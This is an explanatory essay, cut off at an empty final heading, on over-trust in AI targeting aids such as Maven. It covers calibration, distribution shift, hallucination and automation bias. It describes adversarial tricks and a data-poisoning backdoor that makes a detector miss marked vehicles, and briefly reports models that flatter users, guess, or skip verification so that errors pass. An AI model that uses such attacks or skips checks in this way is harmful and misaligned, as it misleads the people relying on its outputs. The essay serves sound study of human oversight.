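# Over-trust in AI Outputs in Military Targeting, and How to Question Them in Combat

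## From AI output to strike: the basic terms

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, rank and describe possible targets. They do this with AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend a target, a ranking or a course of action that a person may accept or reject. Militaries have had simpler decision aids for decades, most of them built on fixed rules that give the same output for the same input. Newer systems learn patterns from large bodies of data, and they have spread quickly. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists Ukraine, Israel and China among the countries adopting or testing them, and reports that every American combatant command held licences for one such system by early 2026. A person still approves the strike, but how much that approval protects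 anyone depends on whether the person can tell a good output from a bad one, sometimes within minutes.

### One building, from detection to damage assessment

In a hypothetical case, a brigade is fighting for a town, and software that compares each day's satellite images with earlier ones flags a three-storey building. Vehicles come and go where none did last week, and two masts stand on the roof. The system labels the building "probable command post" with 87 per cent confidence.

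The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps from finding a possible target, through identification, legal review, approval and strike, to assessing the damage. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, describes a continuous process whose steps may overlap, so the order below is simplified.

An analyst first has to settle what the building is. Software can help by gathering intercepted calls, older images and patrol reports into one file. But calling the building a "command post" goes beyond physical features such as masts and vehicles to make a claim about function, that officers inside are directing troops. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that functional characteristics are often difficult to discern. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in the edition before its 2026 revision, says that plausible conclusions about function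 can involve speculation. The label on the screen therefore contains an inference beyond what the satellite recorded, and the analyst decides whether the evidence supports it.

If it does, the staff nominate the building, which means they propose it as a target. No one has approved a strike yet. Software can rank the nomination against others, but people decide whether hitting the building would serve the commander's objectives, since under Air Force doctrine no target matters merely because it exists.

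The next step is the review of law and civilian harm. Software can compare the location with the no-strike list and help estimate the damage to nearby people and buildings. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI14-417* (2026), an instruction for targeting units, counts this work as part of developing a target. Military lawyers advise and the commander decides, under three principles of the law of armed conflict. Distinction means that attackers may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of feasible precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. The duty to verify bears most directly on AI, because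 the label is what attackers must verify. American doctrine has recently put more weight on this stage. The 2026 revision of the targeting publication adds requirements for mitigating and responding to civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).

Planners then match a weapon and an aircraft or gun battery to the building. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to do well at scheduling aircraft, which they liken to parcel delivery, but doubt that it can reliably choose the weapon. A commander approves or refuses the strike. After approval, software can send the order to the firing unit without anyone retyping it. After the strike, software can compare before-and-after images, and an analyst judges what the strike achieved. That judgment can be wrong without anyone noticing, because rubble shows that the weapon hit the building but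 not who was inside.

The time available for this process varies widely. American air planners work to a 72-hour cycle and allot about 24 of those hours to developing and nominating targets. The Air Force calls this deliberate targeting. It calls the process dynamic targeting when targets are identified too late to include in the plan. A fixed building can fall into either category. If an intercepted call suggests that an enemy general will leave the building in twenty minutes, there are at most twenty minutes to check a label that would otherwise have had a day of scrutiny.

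### What kind of system produced the label

A decision-support system only makes recommendations. It keeps a human in the loop, meaning that no strike goes ahead without a person's approval. An autonomous weapon, in the definition used by Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it. The Pentagon has a separate directive on such weapons. The three researchers are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens human judgment, and they find many instances in which the software appears to have diminished the human role instead. The distinction between the two systems is clear on paper, but in practice it depends on the operator, because if the operator approves recommendations by habit, the software's selection goes unchecked, much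 as it would in an autonomous weapon.

Decision-support systems also differ in what they show that operator. An image-labelling system assigns a class, such as "truck" or "launcher", to an object in a photograph or video. The analyst can look at the same picture and disagree with the label, if the resolution allows it.

A system that scores people combines call records, social-media contacts, movements and similar data into a score for how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by an organisation that tracks civilian harm in war, follows a fictional man named Christo who scores seven out of ten. The army in the story classifies everyone at seven or above as a member of the opposing force. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. The story is fiction and not evidence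 about any real army, but it draws attention to the threshold. Somebody chose seven before the analyst's shift began, and the analyst cannot judge whether that was the right number from three minutes with one man's file.

Language models, the third type, write translations, summaries and proposed courses of action. Checking this text requires the source and someone who can read it. In an example from Airwars, an analyst cannot read the local dialect, the duty translator is away, and the words "launching soon" in a machine translation set off an emergency procedure.

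The invented building could involve all of these at once, with a label on the image, high scores for two men who visit, and a generated paragraph that combines them into an account of a headquarters. A hurried reviewer may count these as three independent pieces of evidence. If the paragraph only restates the label and the scores, there are at most two, and if the men's scores rose because they visited a suspected command post, there may be only one.

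### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Palantir, a data-analytics company, integrates the software. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Maven combines drone video, satellite and radar imagery, intercepted signals, documents, and information about friendly forces and civilian populations on one map. The US command responsible for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024.

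Maven's screen shows a yellow box around each object that an image-labelling model has detected. When the operator selects one, the system proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike it, listing the time to strike, distance and fuel needed for each. The operator can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same program. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that a Pentagon official who demonstrated this sequence described Maven as "magically" turning an observed threat into a targeting workflow. Language models also let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and request courses of action. American forces used the system in the 2026 war with Iran.

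Tools like Maven do make staff work more convenient. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such tools, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If officers no longer have to copy detections between eight or nine separate programs, a command could use the saved hours for checking or for more targets. A single workflow may also remove the pauses when someone used to ask where a detection came from. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgment, but offers no measurement of either.

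The figure most often cited about Maven concerns staffing. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS quotes the passage, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite it and date the achievement to 2022, so all three publications rely on the same source.

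The claim is decent evidence that Maven greatly reduces the labour of moving a target through the process, but not evidence of how many bad nominations twenty people would stop. The comparison does not define "performance" or count the wrong targets for either cell. Its two staffing numbers may not measure the same thing, since the first counts members of a cell and the second counts staff who supported one, and it is unclear how the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers were counted. The conditions also differed. The corps developed Maven in Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that progresses from simulations to live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell worked against an enemy who hid and moved. Probasco's team relied on interviews with unnamed speakers and observed one development exercise.

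That gap matters because, according to Probasco, Army leaders hope firing units will make a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If a cell of twenty people divided those decisions evenly and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Missing, late and deceptive information

Soldiers call the uncertainty around such decisions the "fog of war". Information about the invented building may be missing if a clinic has opened on the ground floor but appears in no database. It may be out of date if the enemy staff moved out overnight and the image dates from yesterday. Or the enemy may have planted it by putting up dummy masts to draw fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to consider an enemy's denial and deception measures, and to compare how long a target will stay in place with how old their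 information is.

Software helps most with delays in passing information within one's own headquarters. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs that keep target lists in spreadsheets, so one office may keep working from an old copy after another has moved a site to the no-strike list. A shared database largely fixes that problem, but software cannot supply a fact that no sensor or informant collected. The 87 per cent figure also offers little protection against decoys, because such a figure typically reflects how closely the image resembles the model's training examples, and a good dummy mast resembles them very closely.

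### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Over-trust means relying on an output more than its actual reliability in the situation warrants. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two resulting errors. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, such as striking a building that houses only a clinic. An error of omission is failing to act or notice because the system gave no alert, as when nobody looks for patients because no warning appeared. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting automated advice that is more reliable than their own judgment. In war this can also harm people, for instance when an officer dismisses a correct warning that a building is a school.

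| | Person follows the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Sound result: the building is a command post and the strike goes ahead | Lost benefit; algorithm aversion, where the advice was more reliable than the person's own judgment |
| **Output is wrong** | Error of commission; error of omission, where the wrong output was silence | Catch: the reviewer stops a bad nomination |

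Calibrated trust means relying on a system more or less depending on how reliable it is in the case at hand. The table has no box for it because it is a pattern over many cases. The 18th Airborne Corps offers a small example. Its soldiers did not believe in the technology at first, and one told Probasco's team that it did not work. With experience they came to use it, and they switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling.

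Counting approvals cannot show whether a reviewer has reached that point. Suppose a system makes 100 nominations, ten of them wrong. One reviewer checks them and rejects 20, including eight of the wrong ones. Another rejects 20 at random, which on average stops two of the wrong ones. Both approve 80 per cent of the nominations, but the first has a catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that a human reviewer stops) of 80 per cent, while the second averages 20 per cent.

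Good outcomes can mislead in the same way. When the target is a real command post, the strike falls in the top left box whether the officer examined the evidence or merely clicked "approve". Only the first officer practised critical questioning, which means deliberately checking an output's source, age, alternatives and consequences before acting on it. This checking leaves little trace in a strike record. The evidence therefore needs to show how often people test the AI outputs they approve, which official assurances about human approval leave out.

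## How targeting systems and language models go wrong

An officer who wants to test an AI output before approving it has to know how such outputs fail, because a check that exposes one kind of error can miss another. Looking at the photograph again may reveal that a "launcher" is a lorry, but not that the entry describing the building as a barracks is ten years old, or that a language model made up the unit inside.

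### How a picture becomes a label

An image-labelling system receives a picture as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, adjusting its internal settings until its answers match the labels. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, notes that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. After training, the early stages respond to edges and textures, the later ones respond to larger shapes, and the last stage gives each possible class a raw score.

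A standard formula then turns the raw scores into percentages. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose a system with only three classes scores a vehicle 4.0 for "launcher", 1.7 for "fuel tanker" and 1.0 for "crane". The percentages are then about 87, 9 and 4.

The percentages always add up to 100, so when the picture shows a school bus, the system has to divide the full 100 per cent among launcher, tanker and crane unless the developers added a class for everything else. The formula also depends only on the differences between the scores. Raw scores of 1.0, −1.3 and −2.0 produce the same 87 per cent, so a picture that matches every class poorly can get the same figure as a clear photograph of a launcher.

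Misclassification often results from too little detail in the image. In a satellite image where each pixel covers half a metre, a twelve-metre truck is 24 pixels long, and a shadow or a net can hide its distinguishing features. The background can also cause errors. If most of the launchers in the training images stood on concrete pads, the model will give a truck a higher launcher score when it is parked on concrete.

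The system can miss a real launcher or mistake something else for one. Operators trade one error against the other when they set the score at which a box appears on the screen. A low threshold finds more launchers but also flags more lorries by mistake, so a single "accuracy" figure is hard to interpret. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect. That figure covers only false alarms, not the people and vehicles the software missed.

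The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that leading general-purpose AI systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image or reason about physical space. Newer models may do better, and the finding does not cover detectors built for satellite pictures. An analyst still has reason to count the vehicles in a photograph personally before passing on a chatbot's total.

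### When the conditions change

Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training data and the conditions of use. The system's settings fit the training images but may not fit new ones. For example, according to ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly over Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different.

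Maven had this problem in Ukraine in 2022. Its training images came largely from Afghanistan. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss how the models were unsuited to snow and to tanks, and how American staff gathered new satellite images and pressed their contractors to retrain the algorithms overnight. Shift can come from new equipment or from wartime changes to old equipment. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the models had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

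The retraining evidently helped. Kraus reports that by May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, with 267 on its busiest day. But these numbers measure output, not how many of the 267 the software had labelled correctly.

Few measurements of such failures are public, and most are second-hand. The best-known comes from Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, whom Defense One quoted in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Air Force Times dates the test to 2021 and says it took place in "real conditions",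 which goes further than Simpson's description.

The usual comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe it as a test of identifying tanks. A newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, gives the same percentages but for identifying "objects", a much broader task.

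| System and task | Familiar or ordinary conditions | Changed conditions | What the account leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force prototype, 2021: recognising missiles | Worked well; no figure | About 25% correct with a new sensor, a new angle and several missiles | Number of images; which change did the damage |
| Maven, reported 2024: identifying tanks, or objects | 60%, against 84% for analysts | 30% in cloud or snow | False alarms; how analysts did in the same weather |
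| Maven models, undated: recognising people | 70% "success" in Afghanistan | 30% in the Philippines, against green jungle | What counted as success; number of images |

In both rows with a starting figure, success fell by half or more. The evidence shows that a change of scene can ruin a working system's performance, but it is too old, and includes too little detail about test conditions, to give an error rate for the models that armies use in 2026.

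The standard fix is retraining, but that requires pictures of the new object in the new setting. Carmakers can send out a vehicle to film more pedestrians, but armies have few photographs of a rival's missile launchers, and fewer still from every angle and in every season. Defense One describes a growing reliance on synthetic training data, which are artificial pictures generated from real ones. These can fill gaps, for example by showing a known launcher from above, but they carry a similar risk because they may differ from real pictures in ways that nobody has noticed.

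How much a given error rate matters also depends on who is nearby. Manson told Bateman that the Pentagon had adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese destroyers from drones, and that the algorithms sometimes succeeded. Some of the people she interviewed would accept cruder recognition at sea, arguing that once civilian ships had had time to leave an area, anything still there would be hostile. This argument relies on the assumption that civilians have left, rather than on the algorithm, to identify a ship as hostile, and it would fail if a fishing boat with a broken radio were still there.

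### What "90 per cent confident" should mean

Simpson was less worried by the 25 per cent than by the program's confidence, which stood at 90. He called it "confidently wrong".

A confidence score is calibrated if, at every level, it matches the share of outputs that are correct. Of 100 vehicles that a calibrated system labels "launcher" at 90 per cent, about 90 should be launchers.

Evaluators test a system's calibration by collecting outputs for which they know the truth, grouping them by confidence score and counting the correct ones in each group. Suppose they check 1,000 labels, of which 600 scored about 90 per cent and 400 about 60 per cent. A calibrated system would get about 540 right in the first group and 240 in the second. If the army then moves the system to another country, the scores might stay the same while only 330 and 160 labels are right. The first group would be 55 per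 cent correct, 35 points below its score, and the second 40 per cent correct, 20 points below. Weighting these gaps by group size gives an average of 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 20 = 29 points, which engineers call the expected calibration error.

Simpson said the Air Force program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". If 90 per cent was its average confidence score, the program overstated its accuracy by about 65 points. His wording could also mean that nine in ten outputs scored above some threshold for high confidence, in which case the 65-point figure would not be valid. On either reading, the scores did not alert an operator to the program's errors.

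Confidence scores can stay high while accuracy falls because of how developers train the system and calculate the scores. Training rewards the system for scoring the correct class close to 100 per cent on the training pictures, but does not usually penalise high scores on scenes that were not among them. An unfamiliar object seen from above may still have a long edge and a row of wheels, and if those features count towards "launcher", the raw score for that class rises. The formula that converts raw scores to percentages then hides how weak the overall match is, because it compares the classes only with one another.

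Engineers can correct the scores by dividing all the raw scores by a constant before applying the formula. With a constant of 2, the 87 per cent in the earlier example drops to 65. They choose the constant that makes scores agree with results on a sample of checked pictures, so the correction works only while conditions resemble those in the sample. After the first snowfall they need a new sample, and it must be large enough to give a reliable result. If a system is right 90 per cent of the time, checking 20 outputs leaves a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way, and checking 400 leaves about 3. Outputs are easier to check on a training range, where someone can walk up to each vehicle and look, than in war, where the truth about a target may emerge only after the strike, if at all.

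An analyst needs scores that are calibrated and that also separate the sound labels from the doubtful ones. A system that gave every vehicle a score of 60 per cent and was right 60 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help the analyst decide which labels to examine first. Scores that meet both requirements on a test range may still mislead when real launchers are much rarer in the search area than they were in the test.

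### Decoys and altered objects

An enemy can also cause these errors on purpose. A wooden decoy launcher can get a high score, as the dummy masts could, and it may fool the analyst too. A human check adds protection only if the analyst has evidence besides the same picture, such as a heat reading or a record of how the object arrived.

Other tricks fool only the software. ARI cites research in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign led an image-recognition system to classify it as a speed-limit sign, though a person would still see a stop sign. These attacks work because a system may rely on different features than people do, so a small change in the right place can shift its raw scores a lot. A person can catch such errors by looking at the original image and not just the label.

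A road sign viewed at close range is very different from a vehicle viewed from a drone, where the distance and angle keep changing. ARI replies that a rival intelligence service has the time and money to study a system until it finds what works. The paper gives no example from combat.

An enemy may also tamper with the training data. This is called data poisoning, and it involves planting altered pictures or false labels so that the finished system makes a chosen mistake, such as missing a certain vehicle whenever it carries a certain marking. Ordinary tests can miss this because the system behaves normally on pictures without the marking. An operator has almost no chance of noticing it in the moment, so protection has to come earlier, from records of where each picture came from and who labelled it.

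### Old records and indirect signs

Some of the worst inputs to a targeting system are outdated database entries. The software can identify a building correctly, look up its coordinates in a database and attach a description that is years old. The screen then shows this morning's photograph with the old description, and the recent photograph can make the whole file look current.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times, explains how American target records become outdated. The central target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, so a correction in one may never reach the other, as happened with an analyst's note about the school at Minab in Iran.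 In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

A faster system built on these records makes the same mistakes sooner. The same article reports that software could also help catch such mistakes by comparing target records with public services such as Google Maps and flagging contradictions for a person to examine. Software is well suited to this tedious and enormous job, and a false alarm takes only a little of an analyst's time.

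Systems that score people rely on a weaker kind of evidence. Developers take records of people they believe are members of an armed group, and an algorithm finds what distinguishes them from everyone else. It then scores everyone on how closely they resemble those people. The data contain only signs that tend to accompany membership.

The US National Security Agency's SKYNET program used people's travel and calls to look for terrorist couriers. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, it gave a high score to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work took him to regions and contacts that a courier might also visit. More data of the same type might not have cleared him, because a reporter and a courier may make the same journeys and calls for different reasons. Relatives, doctors and drivers can be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

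People who have studied the case disagree about whether the software failed. Some call the result an error, while others, including the NSA, saw the algorithm working as designed. Both descriptions can be true. Zaidan did travel like a courier, so his score was correct if it meant only that, and the error was in reading it as "is a member of al-Qaeda".

The accuracy of such a system is harder to measure than that of an image detector because there are few confirmed couriers to learn from. If developers had ten and held two back for testing, the system could only find 0, 50 or 100 per cent of those two. Even a reliable overall error rate would not show which individual results were wrong. Israeli officers reportedly knew of a margin of error in Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza, but they could not use it to identify the wrong names.

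### How a language model arrives at a false claim

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software selects one and adds it to the text. This process can produce a hallucination, which is a fluent, confident statement that the model's sources do not support.

The file on the building with two masts, described earlier, contains a patrol report and an intercepted call. The report mentions the masts and several vehicles but no soldiers. In the call, someone says that "everything must be ready for the 14th". An analyst asks the model which unit has its headquarters in the building.

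The question is worded as if there is a headquarters, so an answer beginning "The building houses the headquarters of the" fits it well. In military writing, a unit's number usually comes next. The file contains "14th", which a caller used as a date. Its presence raises the probability of that token to, say, 55 per cent, far above that of any wording that would lead to "the file does not name a unit". After "14th", the likely next word is "Brigade". Because the patrol report mentions vehicles, the model is then likely to add that the brigade has recently moved in.

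Every token was a reasonable continuation of the ones before it, and no step required checking the finished claim against the file. The early mistake also became part of the input for every later step. Invented details tend to agree with one another for this reason, so consistency is poor evidence that such a paragraph is true.

The 55 per cent measures how well "14th" fits at that point in the sentence, not the probability that a brigade is in the building. If the model adds "high confidence" at the end, those words come from the same process and need the same testing as any other score.

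Current models often avoid this trap. Developers train them to indicate when a file does not contain the requested information, and many now generate intermediate steps before the final answer, a technique that Bengio and colleagues credit with large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. But training can also encourage guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right raises the expected score. Manson mentions instructing a model to check its answer before showing it, and also notes that models tend to agree with the user. A self-check may catch a reasoning error, but it is less likely to catch a false premise in the question, because the model is still working from the same question when it checks.

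Retrieval solves part of the problem. The software searches a collection of documents, gives the model the passages it finds, and asks it to answer from them. This supplies facts the model lacks and gives the analyst something to check, but the answer may still not follow from the passages. The search may return an old report, or the model may confuse two people with the same name or cite a real document for a claim it doesn't make. Machine translation can also introduce errors before the model writes anything, and Airwars warns that translation tools lose meaning in dialect. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed a false 2026 report about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot involved could draw on classified and public material, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese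 Ship*, but this access did not prevent the error.

The error can get worse when someone asks a model to turn an answer into a clean report. Suppose the first answer was more careful: "The intercept may refer to the 14th Brigade, which could mean the building is a headquarters, although the patrol saw no soldiers." The analyst pastes this into a second model and requests a standard intelligence report. The second model doesn't have the intercept or the patrol report, so it cannot check the claim. It predicts what a report of this kind looks like, with a short title and a firm judgment at the top, and that format has no obvious place for "may refer to" or "could mean". The result might open with "14th Brigade headquarters located in three-storey building", list the vehicles and masts as supporting evidence, and leave out that the patrol saw no soldiers.

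A hurried human editor could make the same cuts, but a model makes them in seconds and produces a document that looks like the work of a trained staff. The reader no longer sees the rough wording that might have prompted a question, and may not know that a chatbot was involved. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* reports that in the ship case the analyst used AI again to put the findings into a standard format. Instructing the model to keep every expression of doubt during this second pass, and to mark which statements come from a sensor and which from a model, would preserve much of the important information, though someone would still have to compare the rewrite with the original.

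The measured rate of these errors depends on the test. Answering factual questions from memory and summarising a supplied document are different tasks, and the same model can do well at one and badly at the other. Results also depend on whether refusals count as failures. The Maritime Executive states that recent frontier models are less likely to make things up than older ones, but gives no rate. A relevant test for intelligence work would use intercepts, manifests and poor translations, include questions that the documents cannot answer, and count every unsupported claim.

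Longer reports are also more likely to contain an error. If a report contains 20 factual claims and each has an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 per cent. About one such report in three would contain at least one error. Even a low error rate produces many errors when a system is widely used. TechRadar reports that within five months, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, and had entered tens of millions of prompts. If one answer in a thousand were false, ten million prompts would produce 10,000 false answers. Most would concern nothing dangerous, and many users would notice them.

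### Where software does better, and where people err

Unaided analysts are not a safe standard either. In the Bloomberg comparison they scored 84 per cent, failing about one time in six. Manson describes teams of five who watched drone video all day and still missed a great deal. Kraus points out that the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 involved no help from Maven.

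One member of the Maven team has claimed that those ten people would have lived if the Pentagon had deployed AI on its drone video sooner. No one can test that. Another, who witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". That is too strong, since the machine was worse in the 2024 comparison. Better recognition would help where analysts overlook a child at the edge of the picture, but much less where they see a man loading a car and misjudge what he is doing.

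The better argument for the software is that it fails on different things than people do. During a raid in Maven's early period, when more than half of its detections were wrong, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A detector that poor can still be valuable if people use its detections to decide where to look, but it would be disastrous if they treated each one as an identification. If Maven and the analysts missed tanks independently of each other, at the rates in the Bloomberg figures, together they would overlook only about 6 per cent (0.40 × 0.16). The true share is probably higher, because fog and camouflage hide tanks from both. People would also have to sort through false alarms from both.

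Speed is the clearest advantage of AI tools. In a 2025 Air Force exercise called DASH-2, they produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. Not all of the AI plans would have worked. A fair comparison would count the workable plans on each side and include the time it takes to find them. If an officer needs five minutes to check one plan, checking ten takes 50 minutes, longer than the staff took to write their three.

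Despite its warnings, ARI calls Maven the clearest example of automated recognition that improves accuracy and reduces analysts' errors, but it gives no measurement to support this. The claim may hold for a tired analyst with hours of video over familiar ground, but not for a rested one looking at a snowfield.

### What secrecy hides

Outsiders cannot answer these questions about the systems now in use. Kraus writes that Project Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Manson told Bateman that the public debate needs concrete examples of where algorithms are and are not reliable, and of times when commanders decided not to rely on one.

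A useful test report would state how many images the evaluators used, where the images came from, how many targets the system missed, how many false alarms it raised, and whether its confidence scores stayed reliable in bad weather. It would also name the version of the model, because overnight retraining can raise or lower accuracy and make last month's figure obsolete. Without these details, claims of 95 per cent and 60 per cent accuracy could describe the same software on different days.

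Armed forces have a sound reason to withhold some of this information. An enemy could use a published table of the conditions in which a detector fails to decide when to move and what decoys to build. Armed forces have less reason to withhold the number of test images or whether an independent evaluation exists, and no such reason to keep the table from the officer at the screen, who could see it without the enemy seeing it.

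## Why people defer, and what a human check can catch

An officer can have a full list of a detector's weaknesses and still approve a bad nomination without opening the evidence behind it. Researchers have proposed several causes, from saving effort to following orders. The cause matters because each one predicts a different pattern of mistakes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Effort, time and vigilance

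People may avoid checking an AI's output because it takes effort. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review of research on automated aids, suggests that automation bias may come from a tendency to choose whatever takes the least mental effort. If so, people are likely to check less when the evidence takes longer to open and when other tasks compete for their attention. The review reports that reliance does tend to grow under high workload, and that users often consciously decide to rely on an aid they know is imperfect.

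Civilian users of AI agents described similar choices in interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). They checked less when they were rushing or little was at stake. Some kept approving the agent's actions and checked only whether the final result worked. That habit may be reasonable in software work, where someone can rerun a program that fails, but an officer sees the final result only after the strike. The interviews suggest that high stakes make people more careful, but the review finds more automation bias in high-consequence settings. Both could be true if those settings also tend to be the busiest.

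Time pressure is a separate cause of deference because it can prevent a check that the person wants to make. An officer who would approve an output in twenty seconds may question it if given ten minutes, even with the same opinion of the software. Extra time should help that officer, but it would help less if the officer were reluctant to make the effort, since the added minutes could be spent on something else.

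People can also stop looking for problems when a system usually reports them. Skitka tested this in *Automation*, a report for NASA, with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. They steered continuously while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half had an aid that announced events, and they knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. Of the six events the aid failed to announce, these students missed 2.44 on average, while students without an aid missed 0.18. The aided students still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, because the aid was usually right.

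If anything, the aided students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it actually announced 94 per cent. Such underestimates are common, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, perhaps because people expect automation to be flawless. A questionnaire would have classed these students as distrustful, but their behaviour on the six events showed how much they relied on the aid. They also reported making as much effort as the others, which is weak evidence against the idea that they were deliberately saving effort.

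### How better software can weaken the check

If people relax when a system is usually right, improving the system could let more errors through. Researchers have called this kind of result a paradox of accuracy. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua worked out mathematically when it should happen, then tested it on recruiters.

In his model, a recruiter decides whether a job candidate is good. Software supplies a score, which the recruiter converts into a probability that the candidate is good. The recruiter can act on that probability or investigate, which always reveals the truth but subtracts C from the payoff. A correct decision is worth 1, so investigating yields 1 − C. The recruiter therefore investigates only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C, and otherwise follows the software.

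Suppose C is 0.2 and half the candidates are good. If the software guesses at random, each candidate still has a 50 per cent chance of being good, so the recruiter investigates them all and makes no mistakes. If the software alone would be right 75 per cent of the time, then by the formulas the recruiter skips the investigation for 40 per cent of candidates and gets 4 per cent of all decisions wrong. If it would be right 94 per cent of the time, the recruiter skips 88 per cent and gets 2.2 per cent wrong. As the software's accuracy rises from 75 to 94 per cent, the share of its errors that the recruiter catches falls from 84 to 64 per cent, but fewer errors get through because the software makes so many fewer. The model therefore predicts that more accurate software will worsen results over only part of the range of accuracy.

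Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each, randomly assigned them a perfect AI, a good one, a poorer one or none, and told them which they had. Recruiters with better AI judged candidates less accurately than those with poorer AI. They spent less time on each CV and more often accepted the AI's recommendation automatically. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, so expertise alone may not protect a targeting cell. But no lives depended on these decisions, so an officer may be less willing than a recruiter to skip a check.

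*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites contrary evidence that people with highly reliable aids were faster and more accurate than people with less reliable ones. It also estimates that an aid may do more harm than good when its reliability is below roughly 70 to 75 per cent. Maven's reported 30 per cent in cloud or snow is well below that, though the figures come from different tasks. Deliberately giving officers worse software to keep them alert would therefore be risky.

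People also struggle to stay alert for rare errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people looking for something rare, such as an abnormal blood cell, answer "no" more often and miss it more often. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how keeping people vigilant becomes more expensive as AI improves. If an employer rewarded only caught errors, each reward would have to cover the effort of ten checks when one output in ten was wrong, and a thousand checks when one in a thousand was wrong.

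*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a small test of one possible reason people defer, with AI reviewers in place of people. The drafts under review had a 30 per cent error rate. When the reviewers were told this, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong number reached the client. When they were falsely told the rate was 3 per cent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong number got through in 22.5 per cent of cases. Whenever they opened a line that exposed the error, they corrected it. The test cannot establish whether officers behave the same way, but if they do, a supplier's misleading accuracy claim would make them less likely to look at the evidence that could expose an error.

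### Hidden options, shared responsibility and orders

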